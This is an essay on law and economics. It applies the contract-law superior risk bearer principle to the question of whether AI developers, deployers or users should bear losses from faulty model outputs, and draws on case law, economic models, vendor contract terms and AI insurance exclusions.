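# The superior risk bearer principle and liability for AI harms

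## How the rule picks the party who bears a loss

When nobody has allocated a loss in advance, the superior risk bearer principle places it on the party who could have prevented, insured or diversified it at the lowest total cost. The principle comes from contract law, where *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (Posner and Rosenfield, 1977) proposed it for deciding when a court should release someone from a promise.

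Harm caused by an AI system also raises the question of who should bear the loss. The company that trained the model, the business that built it into a product and the person who used it may each have had some way to prevent or absorb the loss, and their contracts may not specify who pays. The reasoning is easier to follow in the cases where it began, which involved coal mines, grain elevators and rented rooms.

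### When courts excuse a broken promise

Contract liability is ordinarily strict, meaning that a party who fails to perform owes damages whatever the reason. Posner (1986), writing as a federal appeals judge in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.*, recounts that in early English courts even an invasion or a natural disaster did not release a party who had promised without conditions. Anyone who wanted an excuse had to write it into the contract.

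Courts have since recognised three excuses. Impossibility applies when performance can no longer happen. In *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before a concert its owner had promised to host there, and the court released him. Impracticability applies when performance is still possible but would cost far more. In 1916 a California court excused a contractor from digging out more gravel because the rest would have cost ten or twelve times the usual amount per yard. *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* (Wagner 1995) discusses both cases. Frustration protects the paying party when an event makes what he is paying for worthless to him. Henry had rented rooms from Krell to watch the coronation of Edward VII, but the king came down with appendicitis, and the court excused Henry from paying the balance of the rent.

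In the United States, the main text on excusing performance is section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind state law on sales of goods. It excuses a seller when an event makes performance impracticable and the contract rested on the assumption that the event would not happen. Courts also ask whether the party seeking the excuse caused the event or had taken on the risk. They seldom grant relief, according to Camero's *Mission Impracticable* (2015). When the Suez Canal closed in November 1956, shipping companies had to go round the Cape of Good Hope, thousands of miles further. Courts still held them to their contracts, because the closure had been foreseeable and another route was open. The Covid-19 pandemic revived the subject. *Contractual Excuse* (2025) reviews work by scholars who argued that the lockdowns, or the disease itself, should release parties from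 commercial leases, wedding bookings and babysitting agreements.

A phrase like "basic assumption" does not settle who should bear a loss that the contract does not assign. Both sides assumed the canal would stay open, but one of them still has to pay for the longer voyage.

### The reasoning, and the test that follows from it

Posner and Rosenfield, whose argument Camero sets out, based their answer on what the parties would have wanted. A contract distributes risks as well as goods and money, and the parties want to distribute the risks as cheaply as possible because that leaves more for them to share. But bargaining over every remote event would cost more than it is worth, so contracts have gaps. A court should fill a gap with the term the parties would have chosen had they bargained over the event. That term puts the risk on whoever can bear it at the lowest cost.

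Both parties have reason to want the cheapest arrangement, even a seller who might seem better off leaving every risk with the buyer, because the price can reflect who bears each risk. As Shawn Bayern explains in a 2019 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, if a draft contract puts a risk on the wrong party, the two can move it and adjust the price so that each does better than under the draft.

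A court applying the rule first asks whether either party could have prevented the event for less than the loss it threatened. If so, that party should pay, because liability gives it a reason to act. For example, only the seller can guard goods against fire while they sit in its warehouse. Posner and Rosenfield thought that in most true excuse cases, neither party could have prevented the event at that cost. A promisor who could have prevented the failure has usually just breached the contract.

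If neither side could have prevented the event, the court asks who knew of the risk and who could better estimate its probability and the size of the damage. A party can hardly set aside the right reserve against a loss it cannot estimate. The court then considers how each party could absorb the loss, whether by self-insuring, buying a policy, or diversifying so that one failure matters little. According to Camero, the superior risk bearer is usually the party who has to perform, because it understands the work best. The other side is the superior risk bearer only when it could have insured more cheaply.

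A party can therefore be the superior risk bearer because it is better able to insure against a loss, even if it cannot prevent the event that causes it. Posner notes that someone may sensibly promise something he may turn out to be physically unable to do, because he can insure against failing better than the other party can. In the same opinion, he describes the excuses for nonperformance as doctrines for "shifting risk to the party better able to bear it", whether by preventing the event or by reducing its effects.

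In his example, a grower agrees before the season to sell the crop to a grain elevator, a business that buys and stores grain. Blight destroys the crop and the elevator sues. Courts ordinarily excuse the grower. The grower had every reason to fight the blight, so probably nobody could have prevented it. The elevator is better placed to bear the loss because it buys from many growers, whose crops will not all fail in the same season.

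A hypothetical example shows how much spreading the risk helps. Suppose a grower has a 10% chance of losing a $100,000 crop and, for simplicity, that either the grower or the elevator must bear the whole loss. The expected loss is $10,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far results stray from the average, is $100,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or $30,000. If the elevator carries the same risk for 100 growers whose crops fail independently, its expected loss is still $10,000 per contract, or $1 million in all. But good luck on some farms tends to offset bad luck on others, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of farms. It is $30,000 × √100, or $300,000, which is $3,000 per contract.

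This is pooling, the combining of many separate risks so that the total becomes more predictable. (If one blight struck every farm together, the figure would go back up to $30,000 per contract.) Pooling doesn't change the expected loss, but it can lower the cost of bearing risk, which is the amount a party would pay, beyond the expected loss, to be rid of the uncertainty. Suppose the grower, whom a lost crop might ruin, would pay $4,000 for that, and the elevator would pay $200 per contract. Adding the expected loss of $10,000, the risk costs the grower $14,000 or the elevator $10,200. If the elevator takes the risk in return for a $12,000 cut in the price of the crop, the grower is $2,000 better off and the elevator is $1,800 better off.

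In practice, an excuse divides the loss between the parties. A grower excused from paying damages still has no crop and receives no payment for it, while the elevator loses the profit it expected. Wagner rightly emphasizes this division, since it gives a promisor who might be excused a reason to take care.

### Cheapest cost avoiders, deep pockets and express terms

Writers on accident law often look for the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can reduce expected losses at the lowest cost. That party is often the superior risk bearer too, but the two are different parties when prevention is possible but has little effect. The grower in the invented example might, for instance, have a spray that only he can apply, and that he will apply only if he bears the loss.

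| | Total cost if the grower bears the loss | Total cost if the elevator bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No spray exists | $10,000 expected loss + $4,000 cost of risk = $14,000 | $10,000 + $200 = $10,200 |
| A $500 spray cuts the chance of blight to 9% | $500 + $9,000 + $3,600 = $13,100 | $10,200 |
| A $2,000 spray cuts the chance of blight to 2% | $2,000 + $2,000 + $900 = $4,900 | $10,200 |

Either spray saves more than it costs, so whenever one exists the grower is the cheapest cost avoider. With the weak spray the elevator is still the superior risk bearer, because its advantage in pooling outweighs the $500 that the spray would save on balance. With the strong spray the grower is both. (A contract that obliged the grower to spray, and let the elevator check, while leaving the loss with the elevator, would beat either column.)

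Wealth matters in the test only because it helps a party self-insure, so the richer party is not necessarily the superior risk bearer. A rich buyer who depends on a single supplier and knows nothing about the supplier's trade may be a worse risk bearer than a small seller with a cheap insurance policy.

The rule applies only where the contract does not already assign the risk. In 1978 Northern Indiana Public Service, an electric utility, agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for twenty years from Carbon County Coal. The price rose from $24 a ton to $44 by 1985. By then the utility could buy electricity for less than it cost to generate it from the coal, and the state regulator would not let it pass the difference on to its customers. The utility stopped taking deliveries and pleaded frustration and its force majeure clause, which suspends performance when events beyond a party's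 control prevent it. A jury awarded Carbon County Coal $181 million.

Posner refused the excuse on appeal. He did not compare how well the two companies could absorb a fall in energy prices, because the utility had already accepted that risk in the contract. A fixed price puts the risk of a falling market on the buyer, and this contract went further by setting a minimum price while allowing the price to rise.

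### Objections and replies

Bayern reports in Jotwell that the contracts scholar Melvin Eisenberg has argued that courts probably could not administer the rule. Camero notes that evidence about each side's knowledge and insurance options is slow and expensive to collect, and that the judge weighs it after the event, when the event looks more predictable than it was. In an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who were told how a historical episode had ended consistently rated that ending as more probable than people who were not told. The factors can also conflict, since a seller typically knows more about the chance that it will fail to deliver, while the buyer knows more about what the failure would cost. Wagner adds that the parties' own knowledge does not matter where they can buy insurance, because the insurer estimates the risk. For example, a marine insurer may have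 known more about the prospects of the Suez Canal than the carrier or the owner of the cargo.

A defender can say that a court needs only to rank the parties, without pricing the risk, and that the ranking is sometimes obvious. This seems right for the grower and the elevator. It does not help with two large corporations that have similar reserves and the same insurers, and Posner and Rosenfield acknowledged that the question is unresolved when the parties' costs are similar.

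Bruce (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Impossibility Doctrine*, accepted the test but wanted to improve it. On Camero's account, he asked courts to consider what each side had done to limit the damage, and to give less weight to superior knowledge, because a better-informed party has an advantage in negotiation and will use it to shift the risk to the other. Camero uses this point to object to the whole theory, arguing that if informed parties bargain risks away, contracts do not assign risks to the party who can bear them at the lowest cost.

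The objection is weaker than it first appears. If a party has bargained a risk away, the contract assigns that risk and the rule does not apply. If the contract does not assign the risk, holding the informed party liable gives it a reason to warn the other side. Wagner cites a Delaware salvager who promised to raise and float a ship stuck on rocks, and was held to his promise after the ship slid off and sank. He had years of experience, and could have named the danger and limited his commitment before he signed. Still, this argument assumes that the other side will understand the warning and can afford to act on it.

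Another complaint is that a court applying the test considers who could have insured and ignores who actually did. A party may have gone without cover because it wrongly thought the other side was the cheaper insurer, or because it knew the other side had a policy. But if liability followed the policy, buying one would attract lawsuits, and prudent firms would have a reason to stay uninsured. Camero also objects that insurers often lack the data to price rare events, and I find no equally good answer to that.

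 Without a premium to pay, a party must fall back on its own reserves and on pooling.

Some economists would abolish the excuse. Alan Sykes wrote in 1990 that it creates uncertainty and litigation for very little economic benefit. George Triantis argued in 1992 that contracts already allocate unforeseen risks as parts of broader ones. For example, a promise to deliver at a fixed price covers the risk that delivery will become more expensive for any reason, including one nobody imagined.

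Wagner defends the excuse on a different ground, that it discourages people from relying too heavily on a contract being performed. In his example, a merchant has hired a builder to put up a store and must decide how much stock to order before it is ready. The builder has an 80% chance of performing. A small order earns the merchant $700 if he performs and loses $200 if he does not, an average gain of $520. A large order earns $800 or loses $1,500, an average gain of $340, so the small order is the better use of resources. But a merchant who is certain of full damages places the large order, because she collects $800 either way. The excuse gives her a reason to order less, since she sometimes bears the loss herself. Courts keep the builder careful by excusing him only when outside events raise his costs substantially.

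This is a good answer to Sykes and Triantis if the merchant responds to the risk, but Wagner admits that the chance of an uncompensated failure may be too small to change the merchant's order. Nor does it defend Posner and Rosenfield, because Wagner doubts that buyers want insurance from sellers. The price includes the premium, so customers who would lose little subsidise those who would lose a lot. *A New Theory of Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration* (2023) explains the excuses differently, by what parties spend trying to escape their obligations. Because the excuses have rival explanations, the fact that courts grant them is weak evidence that courts are looking for the superior risk bearer.

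### What businesses write into their contracts

If businesses want the cheapest allocation of risk, their contracts should reflect it. In *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, Benoliel (2020) examined 1,926 commercial contracts that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He hypothesized that most sophisticated parties would avoid the superior risk bearer rule because it is expensive to apply and its results are uncertain, and most did avoid it. According to Bayern's review in Jotwell, a majority of the contracts kept the ordinary legal default, and of those that replaced it, none used the superior-risk-bearer formulation and few seemed consistent with it. Benoliel concludes that the rule's value to the parties is in considerable doubt.

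It is unclear how much can be inferred from most firms' silence about the rule in their contracts. Posner and Rosenfield meant courts to apply it when a contract does not assign the risk, so a firm that trusted courts to place the loss on the party who can bear it at lower cost would have no reason to write the rule down. The case law makes it hard to accept Posner's 1986 description of the excuses for nonperformance, which would mean that a firm keeping the default also keeps the superior risk bearer rule. Courts rarely grant the excuse, and according to Camero, they treat foreseeability as a key question, so a silent firm is accepting a cruder test than a comparison of costs. It may do so only because drafting terms for remote events is not worth the time, which is one of the theory's own premises.

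The firms that wrote their own terms are better evidence, because they took the trouble to draft and still chose something other than the superior risk bearer test. Even so, a clause that lists fires and embargoes and assigns each risk to a party could result from the same cost comparison that Posner and Rosenfield had in mind, even if it uses none of their vocabulary. Companies that file contracts with the regulator also tend to be large, and many of these deals are probably between parties similarly able to bear a loss, where the test is least useful. The study is strong evidence that businesses do not ask for a judge to make an open-ended comparison of costs after the event, but much weaker evidence about how they would divide a particular risk they had both foreseen.

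## Developers, deployers and users compared as bearers of AI losses

Suppose a software company builds an AI model into a service that prepares customs declarations for importers. The model sometimes picks the wrong tariff code, and the importer then faces a fine and a shipment stuck at the port. The loss could fall on the developer that trained and supplies the model, the deployer (the software company) or the user (the importer). If their contracts don't assign the loss, the superior risk bearer test depends on who could have prevented it, who could best estimate it and who could absorb it most cheaply. With AI, these are often different parties.

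### Prevention and estimation

The developer chooses the training data, tests the model and adds safeguards. When it fixes a fault, every customer that adopts the corrected version benefits. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers that share a model. The deployer decides what job the model does and whether a person reviews its output. The user writes the instructions and can check the result if he knows enough to recognise a mistake. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a doctor, who can use her training to check an AI reading of a scan, with a client who has replaced his lawyer with an AI tool and has no such expertise.

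The deployer's advantage is greatest where the harm depends on specialised rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2024 that when a registered securities firm uses a generic model, the firm is far more likely than the developer to be the cheapest avoider of securities violations, partly because it has a compliance team. That seems right for breaches of rules the firm knows well, but it is less convincing when an update introduces a fault that no compliance team has seen before.

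It is harder to say whether the developer or the deployer can better estimate the losses. The developer sees failures across all its customers, so it knows more about how often the model goes wrong, but it may not know whether a wrong tariff code costs $200 or $200,000. The deployer knows how much an error would cost but has only its own short record of failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that model providers might eventually supply usage data to insurers, who could then price and monitor a deployer's risk without laboriously testing each system. For now, EconoFact reports, insurers often lack reliable data on AI incidents, so buying a policy does not make up for the parties' own lack of knowledge the way it would for a ship or a warehouse.

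### Pooling, and what a shared model does to it

The developer usually looks strongest on reserves alone. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors. Its insurance for emerging AI risks was at most $300 million, by a disputed figure, and well short of the payouts it might face. Anthropic warned in its 2026 filing to go public that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A deployer typically has less money, but AI may be a small part of its business and it may already carry liability insurance. The importer may have neither reserves nor insurance.

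The developer also has thousands of customers in different trades, but they all run the same model, whereas the grain elevator's farms fail separately. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that one fault in a model can produce simultaneous claims from every business that uses it. Insurers do cover correlated losses such as those from hurricanes, but a hurricane is an outside event with a measurable strength. When a model starts making a new kind of mistake, there is no such outside event and no obvious scale of severity.

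A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss on one deployment, n the number of deployments, and ρ the correlation between the losses on any two of them. The variance of the total is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation per deployment:

σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

With 1,000 independent deployments (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of the average loss per deployment is 3.2% of σ, the standard deviation of the loss from a single deployment. With a correlation of only 0.2, it is 44.8% of σ, about the same as for five independent deployments. Adding more customers then hardly reduces it, because it cannot fall below σ√ρ, or 44.7% of σ.

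The 0.2 is invented, and nobody has the data to measure the real value. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that the clustering of AI losses can only be estimated by analogy with events such as cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents. The sums could still be large. In an illustration in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a 1% chance of a faulty model update that costs each customer $50,000 adds $50 million to a provider's expected claims, which implies 100,000 customers. The provider would actually pay either nothing or, if the update is faulty, $5 billion.

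An insurer could spread its policies over deployers that use different developers. This fails if two developers have built on the same underlying model, and even separately trained models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Deployers' losses should be less correlated than that, since deployers don't all ask their models the same questions, but the result makes full independence unlikely. If the correlation is 0.2 between deployments of one developer's model and 0.1 between deployments of different developers' models, an insurer with a large book split evenly over four developers reduces its risk per policy to about 35% of σ. That is a useful improvement on the 45% it would face with one developer, but still far above the 3% it would face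 if losses were independent.

Making deployers liable doesn't remove the correlation between losses. If they all buy insurance, their insurers hold the same clustered losses that the developer would have held. But correlation is a problem only for someone who bears many of the losses at once. A deployer that can pay a modest loss from its own reserves is no worse off if a thousand other firms suffer the same loss that day. This is a reason to leave small losses with deployers even when the developer has far more money.

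### Adding up the costs

Suppose that in the customs service example, without precautions, there is a 10% chance each year of a wrong tariff code that costs $100,000, so the expected annual loss is $10,000. The importer knows nothing about tariff codes and cannot reduce the risk, and a $100,000 loss might close his business. The table gives invented annual costs for each party if that party bore the whole loss and the others took no precautions.

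| Who bears the loss | Prevention | Remaining expected loss | Cost of bearing risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $2,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $11,000 |
| Deployer | $1,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| User | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Deployer, if human review costs $6,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| Deployer, if insurers exclude AI | $1,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 | $14,000 |

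At the original prices, the deployer should bear the loss. It is the cheapest cost avoider, because its prevention costs and remaining expected loss total $5,000, compared with $7,000 for the developer and $10,000 for the user. It also has the lowest cost of bearing risk.

If the cost of human review increases to $6,000, perhaps because the deployer must hire licensed customs brokers, the deployer's total rises to $13,000. The developer, whose total is $11,000, then becomes the superior risk bearer, and it is also the cheapest cost avoider.

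If insurers exclude AI losses, the deployer must carry the risk on its own reserves. Its total cost rises to $14,000, so the developer is the superior risk bearer. The deployer is still the cheapest cost avoider, because review still costs $1,000 and works as well as before. A court that looked only for the cheapest cost avoider would therefore leave the loss with the deployer, at an extra cost of $3,000 a year.

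### Keeping both parties careful

The table assumes that only the party bearing the loss takes care, so an inexpensive precaution goes unused whenever both parties could help. Suppose the developer's safeguards and the deployer's review together cut the chance of the $100,000 loss to 1%. The two precautions cost $3,000 and leave an expected loss of $1,000. The total of $4,000, before any cost of bearing risk, is lower than either party could achieve alone. But if the developer pays for every loss, the deployer has no financial reason to spend $1,000 on review.

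A deductible, which leaves the first part of each loss with the deployer, can restore the deployer's reason to review. With the developer's safeguards in place, review lowers the chance of a loss from 5% to 1%, so it is worth $1,000 to the deployer only if the deployer's share of the loss exceeds $25,000. The developer must also bear at least about $66,700 of the loss, because its safeguards cost $2,000 and, with review in place, lower the chance from 4% to 1%. A deductible of $30,000 meets both conditions, while the deployer would skip the review at $20,000 and the developer would skip the safeguards at $50,000.

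That range is narrow because every dollar of loss placed on one party weakens the other's incentive to take care. A conditional indemnity avoids this trade-off by having the developer promise to cover the whole loss if the deployer carried out the agreed review. Skipping the review would save the deployer $1,000 but expose it to an expected loss of $5,000, so it carries out the review. The developer then expects to pay in full, so it gains by spending $2,000 on safeguards that are worth $3,000 to it. The risk also stays with the developer, which should bear it if insurers have excluded AI from coverage.

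The difficulty is proving later that the review took place and was more than a click on a button. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) makes the choice among liability rules depend on what the record of a case can establish. It also examines how developers can design the record as well as the recommendation. This is a concern for a deployer whose only evidence of review is in the developer's logs.

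Legal rules can also divide a loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions that divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases. Herbosch proposes a similar division for AI agents, which act with little or no human oversight. He would reduce the developer's liability in proportion to the deployer's carelessness, and would expect more care from deployers who understand the system better. This gives developers a reason to explain their products, since informed deployers take on more of the responsibility. He rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible, though his standard comes close to it in simple cases where the deployer has all the relevant information.

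The obvious weakness of Herbosch's rule is that a developer could give its customers too many warnings to absorb and then argue that they knew everything. Courts would have to ask whether the information was usable as well as whether the developer supplied it. His argument is also mostly about incentives. He mentions insurance as a way for society to share the cost of systems that benefit everyone, but he doesn't compare how cheaply developers and deployers could pool their losses.

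### What the economic models find

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a formal economic model to compare developer and deployer liability. In the model, an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, must choose between a safe course and a risky one that may injure a third party. The expert, called the operator in the paper, corresponds to the deployer. She can buy an AI recommendation and can pay to check it, which sometimes exposes a hallucination (a plausible but false output). If the risky course causes an injury, her reputation suffers no matter who pays the damages. The developer can invest in accuracy beyond a publicly known baseline, but the expert cannot observe that investment.

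In the model, if the expert is liable, she makes the right decisions about when to check the AI and when to take the risk, because she bears all the consequences. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because customers cannot see the improvement and so will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the expert makes worse decisions. She may follow a recommendation she ought to have checked, since somebody else will pay for the harm. She may also avoid the AI altogether, because she foresees that she won't bother to check it and fears for her reputation.

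Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the technology already is. Expert liability can do better only if checking is worthwhile and the baseline accuracy is in a middle range. Once the baseline is high enough, developer liability is always better, because experts stop checking under either rule and only the developer's investment still matters. The paper plots one example, in which the risky course is worth 4 to the expert, the harm is 20 and happens 30% of the time without good advice, and a check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Solving the equations with those values shows that a liable expert ignores the AI if fewer than about 14% of its outputs are reliable, checks favourable recommendations between 14% and 89%, and trusts them above that. Developer liability becomes better than expert liability at a baseline of roughly 65%, well below the level at which checking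 stops being worthwhile. These percentages describe only this invented case.

Developer liability is always better for activities safe enough that the expert should go ahead even without advice, since there is no checking to encourage. If buyers can observe accuracy, expert liability leads to the right investment and the right decisions, because the developer can charge for improvements in accuracy. Reliable independent testing of models would therefore strengthen the case for making deployers bear the losses.

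De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule that resembles the conditional indemnity, under which the developer pays only if the expert checked. This rule encourages checking, sometimes too much, because in low-risk work an expert who would go ahead anyway may check purely to move the loss to the developer. Once the AI is accurate enough that experts prefer not to check, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. Better checking can also make the AI worse. In the plotted example, a check that catches 80% of hallucinations removes 80% of the developer's reason to prevent them. The customs deployer's review might therefore cost more than its $1,000 price if the developer responds by testing less.

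Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, start from the premise that the more a system can do by itself, the less attention its users pay and the worse they perform when they have to step in. Their main example is a driver supervising a partly automated car. Only some users are aware that this happens to them.

In one numerical example, a person working without AI faces an expected cost of 50, counting both effort and harm. A moderately autonomous system reduces the total to 41, including development, and a highly autonomous one reduces it to 39. If users bear the harm, the manufacturer earns more from the moderately autonomous system and builds that. If the manufacturer bears the harm and sells to everyone, it earns 1 from the highly autonomous system and loses 1 on the moderate one, so it builds the highly autonomous system. But it can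 earn 2 by raising the price and selling only to the 75% of users who foresee their own lapses. The remaining quarter go back to working without AI, and the average cost rises to 48, compared with 41 when users bore the harm. Developer liability can therefore improve a product but still increase total harm and expense if it prices out people the product would have helped.

Both models deal with incentives and leave out the cost of bearing risk. In the November 2025 version of their paper, De Chiara and colleagues state that all the players are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses. Obidzinski and Oytana likewise work with expected costs. The models therefore cover the first two columns of the customs table and omit the third, the only column that an insurers' exclusion changes. De Chiara and colleagues also assume that either party can pay in full, but acknowledge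 that the best rule would change if one could not. Even if a developer's model is accurate enough for their analysis to favour developer liability, the developer may still be the worse risk bearer if one fault would bring claims from all its customers and each deployer could have absorbed its own loss.

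## What AI contracts and insurance policies do with the losses

A business that buys access to an AI model takes two risks. The developer may stop supplying the model, for instance because a government orders it to. Or the developer may supply the model as agreed, and the output may still cause harm. Posner and Rosenfield wrote their rule for the first risk, a failure to perform. Whether the rule applies to the second depends on what the developer promised. If it promised only access, a wrong tariff code in the output is not a breach, so there is no failure to perform for a court to excuse.

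### When the developer stops supplying the model

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company suspend a customer if the law forbids serving that customer, if someone attacks the service, or if one of Anthropic's vendors cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic then owes nothing for the customer's losses. It can also suspend customers if serving them would materially increase its costs. Courts give a far narrower excuse for increased costs, and they refused to excuse the shipping companies when the Suez Canal closed. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gave OpenAI a narrower right than Anthropic's, letting it suspend service if the law required it, the customer broke the rules, or there was a security emergency.

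Leaving the deployer with the loss from a government order can make sense even though the deployer cannot prevent the order. Suppose an order has a 2% chance each year of cutting off a model, and each of 10,000 deployers would lose $200,000 before it could switch to another. A developer that had promised compensation would owe $2 billion at once. A deployer that spends $1,000 a year keeping a second model tested and ready might cut its own loss to $20,000, which lowers its expected annual loss from $4,000 to $400. Full compensation would remove its reason to spend the $1,000. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the second supplier has room for everyone who switches that day.)

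This reasoning does not apply to a suspension for higher costs. Anthropic negotiates its own computing contracts and can raise its published prices, so it is better placed than its customers to foresee and absorb a cost increase.

### When the output is wrong

Several contract clauses limit a deployer's ability to get compensation for a bad output. The deployer must first show that the developer broke a warranty, which is a promise about quality. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate. Its customers must decide whether a person should review the outputs, and must tell their own users to check factual statements independently. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement promised that the service would materially match its documentation, but not that the output would be correct.

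Both companies also exclude damages for lost profits and other indirect losses, although OpenAI makes exceptions, including for breaches of its security commitments. Both cap a party's liability at the customer's fees over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's cap covers claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. OpenAI's cap does not protect a party guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI has since replaced the 2025 agreement, but the version dated January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

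A cap at this level can remove the developer's reason to take care. In the customs example, safeguards costing $2,000 lower the chance of a $100,000 loss from 4% to 1% when the deployer also reviews the output. If the deployer pays $20,000 a year for the model, the developer would owe at most $20,000 in damages, so the safeguards save it only $600 on average. It would skip them unless it feared losing customers. Even the $600 assumes that the deployer could prove a breach, which the disclaimers make difficult.

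Developers accept much more responsibility for copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI both give customers an indemnity, which is a promise to pay their losses if someone claims that the service infringes their intellectual property. Neither company's liability cap applies to this indemnity. Anthropic covers claims about its training data as well as its outputs. Google Cloud also covers both, for a list of services that includes the generally available versions of its Gemini models.

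The exclusions matter because deployers rarely use a model on its own. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from combining its outputs with someone else's technology, from the customer's own inputs, or from using an output as a trademark. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain similar exclusions and provide no indemnity for test versions of products. OpenAI also withdraws its protection from a customer that disabled or ignored the relevant filters, citations or safety features. This is close to the conditional indemnity that would keep both sides careful in the customs example. It also avoids some of the difficulty of proof, since it is easier to verify a filter setting than to verify that an employee read a document.

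OpenAI offers no such bargain for other harms. Its 2026 terms make customers responsible for overseeing AI agents and for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. The May 2025 agreement also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims related to the applications they had built. The cap did not apply to either side's indemnity, but OpenAI's covered only intellectual property claims, while the customer's covered anything its application did. If an importer sued OpenAI over a wrong tariff code, the customs software company would have to pay, even if the fault lay in the model. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, for claims related to the customer's inputs or prohibited uses.

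### How common these terms are

The best-known figures on AI suppliers' contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford's CodeX centre, compares AI suppliers' contracts with those for software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent online.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS vendors generally |
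|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights over customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, so the large developers are more generous than most of the market on this point.

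Mack gives neither the number of AI contracts nor their dates. The smallest sample that could produce all of these AI percentages is 24 contracts, though the real number may be larger. With 24 contracts, the 88% with liability caps would be 21, and the SaaS rate would give 19 or 20, so the difference could easily be chance. The 17% with documentation warranties would be four contracts, while the SaaS rate would give ten, so that difference is harder to attribute to chance. On this evidence, AI vendors limit their liability about as often as other software companies and promise less about what their products will do.

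Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) found that customers and suppliers rarely included terms specific to AI in agreements they drafted themselves. Its May 2026 search covered more than 670 publicly filed technology service and development agreements signed since the beginning of 2023.

These contracts still assign AI losses. An ordinary clause that caps a supplier's liability for "any damages" covers losses from a hallucinated answer as well as from a crashed server, even if nobody had AI in mind when drafting it. A court would then enforce the cap without reaching the superior risk bearer test. But a clause copied from an older software contract is poor evidence that either party compared the costs of bearing an AI loss.

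### What insurers still cover

Existing insurance may not pay for the losses that deployers are left with. Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage and a group of other injuries that includes defamation. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, wrote optional generative-AI exclusions that insurers could add to these policies from January 2026. One excludes all three kinds of harm when they arise from generative AI, and a narrower one excludes only the group that includes defamation.

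W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion that would remove cover for almost any use of AI from policies that insure company directors and professional services. AIG and Great American also asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions in 2025, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, so counting the insurers that have sought approval would overstate how many deployers have lost cover.

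The effect of these exclusions on a deployer depends on the kind of harm. A company whose chatbot defames someone could lose cover under either of Verisk's exclusions. They would barely affect the customs software company, because a fine and a delayed shipment are purely financial losses, which general liability insurance does not usually cover. That company would need professional liability insurance, and an exclusion like Berkley's in that policy could leave it without cover for these losses. Even without an AI exclusion, professional policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder took on only by contract. A deployer that has indemnified its developer may therefore have promised to pay for losses it cannot insure.

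Munich Re has sold specialist cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. A policy of this kind would pay if an update made the customs model worse, but not for mistakes the model made at a steady, known rate. This division makes sense for the deployer, which can budget for routine errors more easily than for a sudden deterioration. It leaves the insurer with the part of the risk that is harder to insure, because losses from a bad update are correlated.

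Large customers sometimes require a supplier to carry a stated amount of insurance so that it can pay what it has promised. This requirement achieves little if the supplier's policy excludes AI-related losses, and a certificate showing only the type and amount of cover may not reveal the exclusion.

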